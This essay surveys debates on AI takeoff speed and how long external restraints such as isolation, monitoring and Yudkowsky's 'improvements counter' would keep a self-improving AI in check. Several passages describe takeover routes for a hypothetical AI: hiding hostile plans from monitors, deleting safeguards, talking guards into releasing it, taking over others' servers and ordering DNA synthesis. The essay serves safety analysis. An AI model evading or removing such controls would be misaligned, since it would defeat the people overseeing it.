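# Takeoff speed and how long external restraints on AI stay useful

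## Restraints, goals and the meaning of takeoff

In writing on AI risk, takeoff is AI's progress from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability, and takeoff speed is how quickly this happens in calendar time. People who worry about dangerous AI have argued about takeoff speed since 2001, partly because it affects whether anyone could restrain such an AI from the outside.

Suppose a laboratory runs a new AI system on computers with no connection to the outside world, staff read everything it writes, and a switch can cut the power. These precautions stay useful for as long as the system and its successors remain near human level. If that lasts five years, staff can study how the systems misbehave, fix weaknesses in the precautions and test better ones. But if it lasts only an afternoon, by evening the staff will be guarding a system far cleverer than themselves with equipment they designed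 for one about as clever as they are, and they will have learned almost nothing in the meantime.

### Restraints and goals

An external restraint is any limit on what an AI can do that does not depend on the AI's goals. Examples include isolation, monitoring, restricted access and a shutdown switch. A prison wall works the same way. It holds prisoners whether or not they feel remorse, as long as none of them can get over it.

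The other approach is to build an AI that would do no harm even without external restraints. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer and researcher whose early work set off much of the dispute, called this Friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals are benevolent and stay benevolent as it improves itself. The second condition matters a good deal because an AI that rewrites itself might rewrite its goals too.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, sorts the ways of keeping an AI from seeking power into control of its objectives, its capabilities and its circumstances. Friendly AI belongs under objectives, and external restraints belong mostly under the other two. In one of Carlsmith's examples, scientists engineer chimpanzees that are cleverer than people, confine them in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for vaccine designs and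 business strategies. The chimpanzees do not care about being helpful, and would take power for themselves if that got them more food. The laboratory walls are an external restraint, but the rewards are not, because they work only on an animal that wants them. Carlsmith thinks people would find it hard to resist using the chimpanzees more and more widely, and he would not be surprised if the chimpanzees then got chances to seize power that they never had in the laboratory.

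In *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), Matthew Barnett argues that how much developers need to rely on an AI's goals depends on the takeoff. He considers an AI that behaves well while it is weak and turns on its makers once they can no longer modify it. Developers could try to ensure that no system ever lies about its intentions, or they could shut down bad systems as they notice them. If a newly released AI shoots ahead of the rest of civilisation, Barnett writes, the developers have to get its values right the first time. If each AI is only slightly better than the last, and developers can use existing AIs to watch the new ones, shutting down the bad ones looks much more workable. He expects failures in that case to resemble a poor product launch, like Windows Vista's, though he grants that future AI will differ from today's products in important ways. His optimism depends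 on somebody noticing the bad behaviour in time.

### Speed, continuity and concentration

The terms "slow" and "fast" takeoff have caused a lot of confusion in this debate. Barnett (2020) compiled a catalogue of definitions in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* because when he asked people who argued for one or the other what they meant, the answer was often not what he had expected. Much of the confusion comes from treating three properties as one. Speed is how long takeoff takes in calendar time, continuity is whether it happens without jumps, and concentration is whether one project pulls far ahead of the others.

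A continuous takeoff has no large jumps, and each system is only somewhat better than the one before. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, proposed measuring a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement, and Barnett adopts this measure. A machine that delivers thirty years' worth of progress at once is a thirty-year discontinuity. A weakness Barnett points out is that the measure depends on which past period one extrapolates from. Technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so even a careful forecaster in 1800 would have made a badly wrong forecast by extending the trend.

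Continuous progress can be fast. In 2014 generative adversarial networks, a type of image-making program, produced poor black-and-white pictures of human faces. By late 2018 their pictures were nearly photorealistic. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* uses this example because no research group leapt ahead. Each paper made minor improvements on the last and used more computing power. An AI takeoff could also be continuous but happen faster. If a slightly better AI appeared every week, the field might go from human level to far beyond it within a year, and no single step would surprise anyone who had been following the trend.

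A takeoff can also be slow on average but contain one large jump. Suppose it lasts twenty years. For nineteen of them, AI systems gradually improve to slightly above human ability, and then a single discovery takes one system the rest of the way in a month. The people in charge of restraints would face that jump with the restraints they had built for gradual progress. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, gives nuclear weapons as a historical example of a jump in explosive power, and adds that such jumps have been rare in technology.

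Concentration does not require a jump either. Barnett's example is the rifle, which got a little more accurate each decade, yet gave nations rich enough to manufacture it a large advantage over those that were not. Takeoff can also be fast without being concentrated. The economist Robin Hanson expected machine intelligence to make the world economy double in a matter of months, but doubted that any one project would outstrip everybody else.

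A hard takeoff, or "foom", is a takeoff of weeks or less, which people usually imagine as one system pulling far ahead of everything else. The usual mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the design of AI and each gain helps produce the next. Carlsmith reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a single system working on itself, and uses "intelligence explosion" for any AI-driven feedback that makes ability grow explosively for a while. He warns that feedback can also die out, so its presence alone doesn't show that an explosion will follow. A takeoff might also be fast without such feedback, for instance if plenty of computing hardware were already available when somebody found the software to exploit it. Feedback also need not produce a jump. On the continuous view, somebody will have built a nearly ultraintelligent machine before anybody builds an ultraintelligent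 one, so the newer machine will start with only a modest advantage over people and the machines they already have.

Each property affects restraints differently. Calendar time determines how long people have to find and repair a fault. Continuity affects how much they can learn from weaker systems, since a measure that held the last AI is more likely to hold the next if the next is only slightly more capable. If nobody is far ahead, other AIs of similar ability can help with guarding. Carlsmith thinks serious risks can arise even if takeoff is not fast, discontinuous or concentrated.

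### Bostrom's three classes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave speed its best-known scale in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His clock starts when a machine is roughly at human level and stops at strong superintelligence, by which he means an intellect vastly greater than that of all present-day humanity combined. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists his classes:

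- A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries.
- A moderate takeoff takes months or years.
- A fast takeoff takes minutes to days.

Bostrom thought that a slow takeoff would give governments and other institutions time to react, and let people test more powerful systems in small steps. His scale of takeoff speeds leaves out takeoffs that last weeks, which are too long for his fast class and too short for his moderate one. A hard takeoff, in the sense used here, covers the fast class and part of this gap.

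Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one. He treated the rate at which a system improves as the effort going into improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", his word for how hard the system is to improve. He expected the effort to grow once a machine reached human level, at first because success would attract money and attention. Later the machine would reach "crossover", the point after which most of the effort comes from the machine itself. He thought recalcitrance might well fall over the same period.

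*Superintelligence 6* disputes the argument and identifies its most controversial step as the assumption that a project improving quickly before crossover will either explode at once or reach crossover soon. It uses Google as an example. If Google made searching 10% faster, employees who spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches would save only 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would come 1.0005 times as fast. This kind of loop has little effect unless the product does a very large share of its maker's work.

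Other writers divide takeoff speeds differently. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, distinguishes only a hard takeoff, which lasts minutes, hours or days, from a soft one, which lasts perhaps many months or years. For him, the difference matters in practice because a soft takeoff may give people a chance to intervene if the early systems turn out to have flawed designs. He also argues that if the designers have got the AI's goals right, a hard takeoff would be less disruptive than a soft one, because a more intelligent system would act with more insight and skill. So people fear a fast takeoff largely because it would leave no time to correct a mistake, and someone certain of the goals could welcome the speed.

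Tom Davidson, whose model of takeoff is much discussed, asks how long it will take to get from AI that can automate 20% of jobs to truly human-level AI, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten. That interval ends about where Bostrom's begins, so two forecasters could both predict a three-year takeoff and mean different periods, one right after the other. The summary also notes that a "slow" takeoff, meaning a smooth one, can put AI ahead of a "fast" one at every date, because the smooth curve starts rising earlier.

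The most recent literature review of these definitions is *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the prose, which the researchers checked and revised. The review is a useful summary of the different positions but adds no new evidence on which is right. It compares Bostrom's measure with that of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Sarma and colleagues write that the two measures can diverge if ability rises quickly inside laboratories before anyone deploys the results. Economic output would then change little while the laboratory's restraints were already under strain. Bostrom's kind of measure is better for questions about restraint because it tracks what an AI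 can do, which determines whether a restraint holds.

The same survey describes three views of how fast takeoff will be. On the gradual view, AI speeds up AI research slightly before it speeds it up a lot, and going from human-level to substantially superhuman AI takes years. On the rapid view, automated research compresses years of progress into months or weeks. The third view expects persistent bottlenecks in hardware, data or theory, so a decade or more might pass between AI that can do all AI research and AI that is superhuman at practically everything.

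### The useful period

Bostrom's scale covers the whole rise in AI ability, but restraints matter for only part of it. The danger threshold is the ability at which an unrestrained AI with bad goals could do catastrophic harm. Below it, a failed restraint may be damaging or embarrassing, but the world easily survives. The restraint limit is the ability beyond which the best available restraints no longer hold. The useful period is the time between an AI's reaching the danger threshold and its passing the restraint limit, when restraints can prevent a catastrophe.

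People who value restraints usually have in mind moderately superhuman AI, which is better than people at much important work, and so worth having, but still weak enough for well-built restraints to hold. How long AI stays in that range does not depend only on how long the whole takeoff lasts. In the twenty-year takeoff described above, the useful period is less than a month if the danger threshold and the restraint limit both lie within the final jump, but it could be a decade if both lie within the nineteen quiet years. If the best restraints already fail against AI too weak to be catastrophic, there is no useful period, however slow the takeoff.

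Describing AI progress in levels is a simplification. The researcher Tobias Baumann, whose view Barnett records, objects to definitions that rely on AI reaching "human level" at a single moment, since AI will probably surpass people in some fields well before others. The same objection applies to the danger threshold and the restraint limit. An AI might be poor at most jobs but very good at breaking into computers, and the people restraining it need to know about the second ability. Any single measure of progress will miss some of this variation. A common measure is the time horizon, from the testing organisation METR, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

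### The parties

The dispute over speed and restraint has involved fairly few people. Yudkowsky made the case for relying on an AI's goals in *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, and in 2008 he and Hanson debated whether a single system would jump ahead of the world. Bostrom's book followed in 2014. Few people actively criticised foom in those years, and Barnett says that anyone who did was likely to be taken for a follower of Hanson. That changed from 2018, when Christiano and AI Impacts gave reasons, largely independent of Hanson's picture of the future, to expect continuous progress. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a digest of later exchanges between the two sides, calls them gradualists and catastrophists, with Christiano the leading gradualist and Yudkowsky the leading catastrophist. "Gradualist" is slightly misleading, because Christiano also expects AI progress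 to accelerate dramatically.

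## The Friendly AI case against restraints, 2001 to 2008

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) argued for Friendly AI over nearly three hundred pages. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit that intended to build a self-improving AI, published it that June. Most of it is about how to structure such an AI's goals, and Yudkowsky gives his reasons for distrusting restraints in remarks spread over several chapters.

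Near the start, he tells designers not to use any solution that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such solutions might work very well in the short term but will fail utterly in the long term. A locked room is one such solution, since it holds only an occupant who can't work out how to leave. He adds that it is "conservative" to assume that nobody can forcibly constrain an AI.

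### A bridge-builder's caution

Yudkowsky means a designer's caution, which is to prepare for the dramatic case because a design that can handle it will probably handle milder ones too. A cautious forecaster instead wants strong evidence before predicting anything dramatic. People planning a toll bridge use both kinds of caution. They assume that only half the expected drivers will turn up when they forecast revenue, but they design the structure for ten times the expected number, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks.

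He sets the two kinds of caution side by side in a table of six assumptions. In shortened form:

| Subject | Cautious forecast | Cautious design assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Slow, and needs human help or real-world trials | Rapid and self-directed, without human input during the changes |
| Starting point | An AI must be near human level before it can take off | A self-modifying system without general intelligence can begin the climb |
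| Takeoff | Months or years | Weeks or hours |
| Changes the goals must survive | Minor | Drastic |
| Power | An AI has to cooperate with people to succeed | An AI has its own advanced nanotechnology, and threats and bargains may not work on it |
| Errors | Somebody can unplug the first version if it goes wrong | The first version must contain no error that people can't recover from |

The rows on takeoff and errors are connected. People can unplug a faulty AI if they have months to notice the fault, but they probably won't notice in time if the takeoff lasts only hours. The row on power matters too, because an AI that can build its own machinery atom by atom, which is roughly what he means by advanced nanotechnology, hardly needs the laboratory's electricity, even if it took years to reach that point.

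The demand to get it right the first time applied only to errors that would leave the AI unwilling to find and correct its programmers' mistakes. Yudkowsky expected programmers to make other kinds of mistakes. In a second table he even assumes, to be conservative, that they make fundamental philosophical errors, and much of the document describes an AI that would want to find and correct them.

The second table also covers monitoring. A cautious designer assumes that an AI's thinking is opaque and that an AI trying to hide hostile plans would probably succeed, while a less cautious one might assume that people can observe the AI's thinking and so know that it is Friendly. If there are many AIs, the cautious designer assumes that a single bad one among millions can do severe damage, and doesn't count on the majority to keep it in check.

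Yudkowsky planned around the extreme case because its stakes were so large. An AI that runs a city's traffic is responsible for a few million lives, while a superintelligence is responsible for billions. If only the number of lives counts, a 0.1% chance of the superintelligence should weigh as much as the certainty of the traffic controller. Yudkowsky didn't think he decided strictly by numbers, but he thought the comparison made a sound point about which cases to prepare for.

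This kind of caution is a guide to what a designer should prepare for, not evidence about what will happen. It also applies to both an AI's goals and its external restraints, since the designer of each should assume that the other fails. A project that followed the bridge-builder's rule throughout would therefore build both carefully designed goals and restraints.

Besides arguing from caution, Yudkowsky wrote that he pictured an ultrarapid takeoff because he thought it was the most likely kind. His default scenario was a single self-improving AI that becomes superintelligent and gains, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world. He expected this because he thought each improvement would help produce the next, a claim he later defended against Hanson.

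### Speed, limited intelligence and the wrong stage

*Creating Friendly AI* makes three separate objections to restraints, which are easy to confuse because Yudkowsky believed all of them. The objection based on speed is that there will be no time. If takeoff lasts hours, the whole period in which restraints are useful might fall within a single night. Yudkowsky considered some film clichés about AI fairly realistic, including a newborn AI taking over the world's entire computer network in five minutes.

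The objection from limited intelligence is about ability. Yudkowsky thought that an unFriendly AI smarter than humans would probably mean a total loss for humanity, even if its makers kept it in a basement with no internet connection and only a text terminal. He also played a confined AI in role-plays and persuaded some of the volunteers guarding him to let him out. If he was right, such confinement would probably fail whether the AI took a weekend or fifty years to become that intelligent.

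His last objection was that restraints come in too late. He thought films had taught people to see AIs as resentful servants, an outlook he called the "adversarial attitude". People with this attitude add safeguard after safeguard against things an AI would do only long after it had begun to go wrong. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote. He wanted programmers to aim instead for "unity of will", in which the AI comes by itself to the wishes that an idealised, altruistic person would have, and nobody needs to impose them. He also favoured this approach because a self-modifying AI can delete whatever its makers bolt on, so the features that last are those it would put back if they went missing.

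Yudkowsky still allowed for safeguards in a Friendly AI. He argued that if a danger is real, a Friendly AI will see it too and help to guard against it. For instance, radiation might flip a bit in its memory and produce a mind that the present AI would regard as unFriendly.

If takeoff is slow, the objection from speed no longer applies. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later article on Astral Codex Ten, says a slow takeoff would also remove much of the pressure to have everything right in advance.

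The objection from limited intelligence still holds if takeoff is slow, because slow progress only delays the point at which restraints fail. The delay could matter, though. A solution that works in the short term would work for an afternoon if takeoff lasted an afternoon, but it might work for most of someone's career if takeoff lasted twenty years. Yudkowsky, however, seems to have thought that the gap between the danger threshold and the restraint limit was narrow. He urged his readers to absorb the idea that the step from human to slightly more than human is as large as the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. If that is so, the restraint limit may lie barely above human level, and restraints would be of little use even in a slow takeoff.

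The objection about the wrong stage is partly right, but "already lost" is too strong for a weak AI. If a system far below the danger threshold stops wanting to be Friendly, its makers can switch it off and examine the fault. They have lost only if the system is already out of their reach, or will be before they find out. A fast takeoff makes it likely that they find out too late, but this can also happen in a slow takeoff if the AI hides the change. The assumption about opaque thinking therefore matters at any speed, as does the point about bolted-on features once an AI can rewrite itself.

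### The improvements counter

Yudkowsky nevertheless designed an external restraint himself. An AI becomes able to take off when it has enough computing power and is good enough at rewriting its own code. Neither depends on how far its programmers have got in making it Friendly, so its goals might still be half finished at that point. He therefore wanted a way to make the AI wait for its programmers to catch up, which he called "controlled ascent".

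His cautionary example was Eurisko, an early program by Douglas Lenat that improved its own rules of thumb. He thought there had been a tiny but real chance that Eurisko would take off when Lenat first switched it on. As far as he knew, nobody had considered this a risk, and nothing prevented a takeoff except that it turned out to be impossible. When somebody on the Manhattan Project wondered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, physicists had at least done the calculation.

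The improvements counter is a safeguard for a primitive program of the same general type. It counts the improvements the program makes to itself, such as creating a rule of thumb or tuning a parameter. In the simplest version, if a program that normally makes 1,000 improvements a day makes 50,000 within 24 hours, the counter pages the programmers, saves the program and shuts it down. The counter checks the total at every improvement because Yudkowsky thought a self-improving program might advance very far in an hour.

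He then refined the counter so that it tallies only improvements no programmer has validated. At the end of each working day, someone presses a switch to approve the improvements so far, and the tally starts again. If everybody goes on holiday for two weeks, a program working at its normal pace builds up 14,000 unapproved improvements, and nothing happens. If it is making 10,000 an hour while the programmers watch and see no reason to stop it, they can keep pressing the switch to let it run.

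He also came to think that an immediate shutdown was too drastic, and rather adversarial. The refined counter responds in stages:

- At 10,000 unapproved improvements it can send the programmers a small alert.
- At 50,000 the program stops pursuing self-improvement but stays on.
- At 51,000 the counter saves the program and shuts it down.

The gap between the last two figures allows for learning that happens automatically, even when the program isn't trying to improve itself.

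Suppose the program normally makes about 42 improvements an hour, and one evening that pace starts doubling every hour. The alert goes out after nearly eight hours, and the halt comes a little over two hours later. If the program keeps improving despite the halt, it makes the next 1,000 improvements in under a minute and a half, and then the counter shuts it down. A counter that checked only on the hour would have let the program run about 35,000 improvements past the mark.

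Yudkowsky acknowledged that the counter measures the number of improvements, not their quality, and that a program might become generally intelligent within its first 50,000 improvements. He reckoned that it offered 90% of the possible benefit for 10% of the effort. Most alarms would go off when no takeoff had begun, but programmers would want to be present for any steep rise rather than discover it the next morning. He recommended the counter for every self-improving system, even if its makers were not trying to build a general intelligence.

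Yet he called it a makeshift, because the AI does not know what the counter is for. While tidying its code, it might mistake the counter for a bug and remove it. The counter therefore has to act before the AI can rewrite all of its own code, and he thought a threshold of fifty normal days' work would probably be early enough. Even if a more mature AI never found the counter, it would notice that eight hours were missing or that its self-improvement had been switched off. If its goals favoured self-improvement, it would have reason to treat this as a fault and repair it.

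He concluded that beyond a certain point, safeguards must be cooperative, meaning that the AI's own goals have to justify them. In the cooperative version, the AI believes that improving itself without outside guidance may make it unFriendly. It compares how much it has grown with how much guidance it has received. When growth gets too far ahead, the value the AI assigns to further growth drops from, say, +1,000 to −100, and it stops and calls the programmers. If growth continues past the next boundary, the value falls to −10,000, and the AI goes into stasis until they arrive.

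For an AI of middling intelligence he combined the two methods. The AI would have goals to stop improving at 50,000 and to shut down at 51,000, and the code would trigger an emergency shutdown at 51,050 if those goals failed. The makers could leave the emergency shutdown undocumented, provided that an AI which discovered it later would agree that it had been a reasonable precaution, but a safeguard that works only because the AI agrees with it is no longer an external restraint.

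Yudkowsky thought even an agreed pause could not last forever, because an ascending AI would eventually reach what he called the Bayesian Boundary. At that point it would understand its programmers well enough to predict anything they might tell it, so hearing it from them would add no information and there would be little point in waiting for them. He expected to be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during any controlled ascent.

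The counter complicates the link between speed and restraint, because it is meant to change the speed. It acts while the AI is still weak, pausing a fast takeoff at its start for as long as the programmers need. It is therefore most valuable to people who fear a fast takeoff, and would be much less useful in a slow one. If the pace of improvement doubled every six months and the programmers validated the results daily, it would take nearly three years for a single day's improvement to trigger the counter, and by then they could validate more often.

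The LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff*, a later reference page, describes a hard takeoff as one in which an AI rises rapidly in power "without human control". This makes the failure of restraint part of the definition. But Yudkowsky's scheme for controlled ascent only makes sense if people might be able to prevent a rapid rise from leading to a loss of control.

### Preparing for a jump

Yudkowsky (2006) had drafted his next long treatment of the subject by August of that year. Oxford University Press published it as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes. In it, he asks the reader to grant that an AI can make a sudden, sharp leap in intelligence, and works out what follows. He no longer states as an explicit premise that takeoff would take hours.

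The first consequence is that the work has to start early. Yudkowsky argues that people cannot count on distant warning, because those who lived through past technological revolutions usually didn't see them coming. The methods of Friendly AI will take years to develop, so nobody can invent them at the last minute and add them to a finished machine. Somebody must therefore solve the problem before anyone builds a general AI. The shorter the interval between a harmless AI and a dangerous one, the more of the work must be done before that interval begins.

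The leap also raises the standard the methods must meet. They must work even if programmers cannot monitor the AI, rewrite it against its will, or threaten it with superior force. They also cannot depend on a "reward button", which a smarter AI could take away from the programmers. This rules out most external restraints as a basis for safety.

But he then says that nobody should make such assumptions, whether or not there is a leap. In his view, an AI that looks for ways round its own security is badly made even if the security holds. Its makers have deliberately started something that will try to hurt them, which he compares to pointing a shotgun at one's own foot and pulling the trigger. This objection to restraints does not depend on takeoff speed. He still leaves some room for restraints, because he writes that an AI that does not want to hurt anyone is the primary and indispensable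 precaution but doesn't claim that it should be the only one.

He also discusses how fast an AI thinks, which is easy to confuse with takeoff speed. He argues that nothing in physics prevents a mind from running a million times faster than a human brain. Such a mind would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. Even if its makers had taken decades to build it, it would finish its plans before a guard could read the first line of a log. Restraints that depend on a person reacting in time would therefore fail, though its speed alone would not weaken a physical barrier such as a locked door.

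One other claim in the chapter would apply in a slow takeoff. An AI may behave well during development, when it can get what its goals favour only by doing what its makers intend, and behave catastrophically once it is clever enough to get the same thing by other means. Yudkowsky's example is an AI trained to value smiling human faces. While it is weak, it pleases people. Much later, when it has the power, it covers the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles. People could have kept the weak version securely confined for ten years and collected a great deal of reassuring evidence, without learning how it would behave once it was powerful.

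Yudkowsky writes in the chapter that in a field where slow improvement was the cautious assumption, he would demand a plan that still worked if an AI stayed near human level for years. He didn't think AI was such a field, because a plan that relies on gradual progress fails catastrophically if AI leaps ahead, while Friendly AI work done in preparation for a leap is still useful if progress is gradual. This is a fair argument for working on Friendly AI first, but it gives no reason to leave out restraints if a project can do both.

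### Whether eventual failure makes restraints useless

Yudkowsky never explicitly argued that restraints are not worth building because they will eventually fail, and the improvements counter suggests that he didn't believe this as a general rule. But his ban on solutions that rely on limited intelligence invites the inference. It is invalid as it stands, because a restraint that eventually fails can still last as long as it is needed, just as an anaesthetic can wear off after the operation is over.

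So the argument needs another premise, most obviously that the useful period will be too short for anyone to use. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the first AI with humanlike skill at AI research might reach superintelligence faster than researchers and policy-makers can develop adequate safety measures. Suppose the work on goals still needs five years when AI reaches the danger threshold. Restraints that hold for six hours would provide about a hundredth of one per cent of that time, while restraints that hold for three years would provide more than half of it and let researchers study dangerous systems in the meantime. The researchers would still be two years short, but they may have found better restraints or persuaded people to stop.

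In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky also thought it more likely that Friendly AI is solvable but nobody gets round to solving it in time than that it is humanly impossible. This makes time matter more, because extra time can help only if the problem is solvable.

Another possible premise is that building restraints does harm. Yudkowsky said that a programmer who starts thinking in terms of controlling the AI is no longer fit to work on Friendliness, because the work requires sympathy with the machine. That may be true of some programmers, but he offers no evidence beyond his own sense of the work, and a project could have other people build the restraints. False confidence is a more serious harm, because a laboratory that believes its restraints will hold may go ahead with an AI whose goals nobody understands. Yudkowsky said he assumed large jumps partly because the assumption discourages proposals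 to rely on restraints in this way. That is no reason to expect jumps, but the danger is real at any takeoff speed. How much this danger counts against restraints depends on whether the laboratory would have built the AI without them.

The last premise concerns other developers' AIs. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky considers a plan to build AIs that choose not to grow beyond a fixed level. He argues that these AIs make no difference to the outcome if they can neither defeat AIs without such a limit nor prevent people from building them. People would keep building AIs until one became a superintelligence, good or bad. The same applies to an AI that its makers confine. A laboratory might restrain its own AI perfectly for ten years while a less careful rival builds an unrestrained one in the fifth. The restraint would then have delayed unrestrained AI by five years, which is useful only if somebody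 uses that time to finish the work on goals or to stop the rival.

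## Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether one system would jump ahead

How much a careless rival matters depends partly on how far apart AI projects are in capability. If one project's AI can far surpass all the others in a few weeks, nobody outside that project will be able to restrain it. Yudkowsky expected such a jump, and Hanson thought it very unlikely.

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared, and Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts and adds a transcript of a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011. The motion there was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had.

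Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the motion suggests. Both thought that machines would eventually do most of the world's thinking, and that the change would be enormous. Hanson thought there was only a small chance that Yudkowsky was right, but he told the audience that somebody ought to be working on the possibility.

### How a foom would go

At Jane Street, Yudkowsky summed up his picture of a foom with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team combines its own new insights with other researchers' published work, and works in its basement until it has an AI that can reprogram itself.

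In Yudkowsky's scenario, progress depends on the programmers, and may take them years, until the AI can make substantial improvements to itself and keep making them. He thought the AI would probably reach this point well before it could write its own textbooks on AI. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next, so it soon gets close to the limits of the computers it runs on.

The AI then needs more computers. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes it buying or stealing time on other people's servers, which gives it orders of magnitude more hardware without waiting for a new chip factory. By the time these easy gains run out, it is clever enough to work out how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular machinery, which builds much faster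 processors.

The spare hardware matters for restraint because an AI without a network connection can't reach it. Such an AI could still rewrite its own software, but its improvement would stop near the limits of its makers' machines. Nobody in 2008 knew how high those limits were. If a basement's worth of computers was enough for an AI to persuade people to release it, isolation would have delayed the foom only slightly.

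Hanson took Yudkowsky to be predicting that an AI would go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world in about a week. He guessed that this meant growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude, or sixty doublings, at a rate of about one every three hours. The world economy takes about fifteen years to double. Yudkowsky replied that twenty orders of magnitude in a week didn't sound right. He expected some years of work to bring the AI to the critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of growth before it had advanced nanotechnology, and more after that. This is presumably why *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts his estimate for the whole process at anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts counting.

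Those preparatory years do not help much with restraint, because the AI is still weak and mostly harmless. People could use the time to build better restraints, but they would have no dangerous system to test them on.

### Feedback that fades and feedback that explodes

Self-improvement can stop after one round. Some compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run, can optimise their own code. Such a compiler gets faster once, but running it on itself again produces the same program. Yudkowsky used this example himself, and said that most AIs wouldn't take off.

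Whether one system would jump ahead depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky called this the return on cognitive reinvestment and represented it loosely by a number, *k*. Suppose a project gives its AI a 10-point gain in ability, on some scale, and the AI uses each gain to produce another that is *k* times as large.

| Round | Gain if *k* = 0.5 | Total | Gain if *k* = 1.5 | Total |
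|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 22.5 | 47.5 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 19.98 | 384 | 1,133 |
| 20 | almost 0 | almost 20 | 22,168 | 66,485 |

With *k* at 0.5 the AI never gains more than 20 points in total, while with *k* at 1.5 it gains more than 66,000 in twenty rounds. But the table doesn't show how long a round takes. The explosion lasts two decades if each round takes a year, and less than three weeks if each takes a day.

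Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with the first man-made nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. The team gradually pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod until *k* reached 1.0006. The reaction then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing roughly 16,000-fold, before they shut it down. They had time to do so because the reaction could not grow without the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that were released late, by decaying fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same *k*, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second and grown by the same amount in under a second and a half.

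Fermi's control rod worked as an external restraint because he understood the pile well enough to predict what would happen when the rod was pulled out another twelve inches. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody understands intelligence that well. He also warned against taking the comparison too far, because an AI might work against its restraints, which uranium bricks do not do.

Yudkowsky then set out three possible futures. In the "fizzle", *k* is below one. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more work for each further step, so an AI that puts a million units of effort into improving itself might gain only 6, the logarithm of a million. If it adds those 6 to its effort and tries again, it gains 6.000003. AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann might then be possible but not worth the money. In the "combustion", *k* is slightly above one, as it seems to have been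 for the world economy, and AI gradually speeds up growth everywhere. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, though he noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed it. In the "explosion", *k* is far above one, and the AI can reinvest its gains quickly.

Yudkowsky expected the explosion because an AI could use its progress to improve its own mind, which people have never been able to do. Farming, science and computers all made further progress easier, but the people doing the work had the same brains as before. During the blog debate he had tried to show what difference this makes by imagining engineers who double the speed of computers every 18 months and are themselves minds running on the newest computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months of calendar time, and the one after that takes four and a half. All the doublings together take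 three years, at the end of which computers would be infinitely fast.

If *y* is the time the engineers experience and *t* is calendar time, then d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, which gives *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), so *y* goes to infinity as *t* approaches the date *C*. Yudkowsky said that physical limits would prevent this and that he did not mean the story as a realistic forecast. The story also allows for obstacles. If engineers running at 64 times human speed get stuck for ten years of their own time, about eight weeks pass on the calendar.

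Hanson objected that Yudkowsky's model left out factors that even the simplest growth models usually include. He argued that in a real economy dozens of things improve together and reinforce each other, yet the result is usually steady exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone can produce a curve that goes to infinity by picking two factors that speed each other up and ignoring diminishing returns. A real foom, he said, would require a feedback loop much stronger than everything that damps it.

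Hanson has the stronger argument here, because the equation assumes the strong feedback that Yudkowsky needed to establish. But long-run exponential growth can't settle the question either, because nobody during that period could redesign their own mind, as Yudkowsky thought an AI would.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky drew his evidence for strong returns from human evolution. Animal brains improved for hundreds of millions of years, mostly producing animals with slightly better instincts or memory. Then, in the roughly seven million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split, one animal acquired language and mathematics and came to dominate the planet. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises the argument, humans have about four times as many neurons as chimpanzees, and chimpanzees about four times as many as rhesus monkeys, but only the step from chimpanzees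 to humans changed the world.

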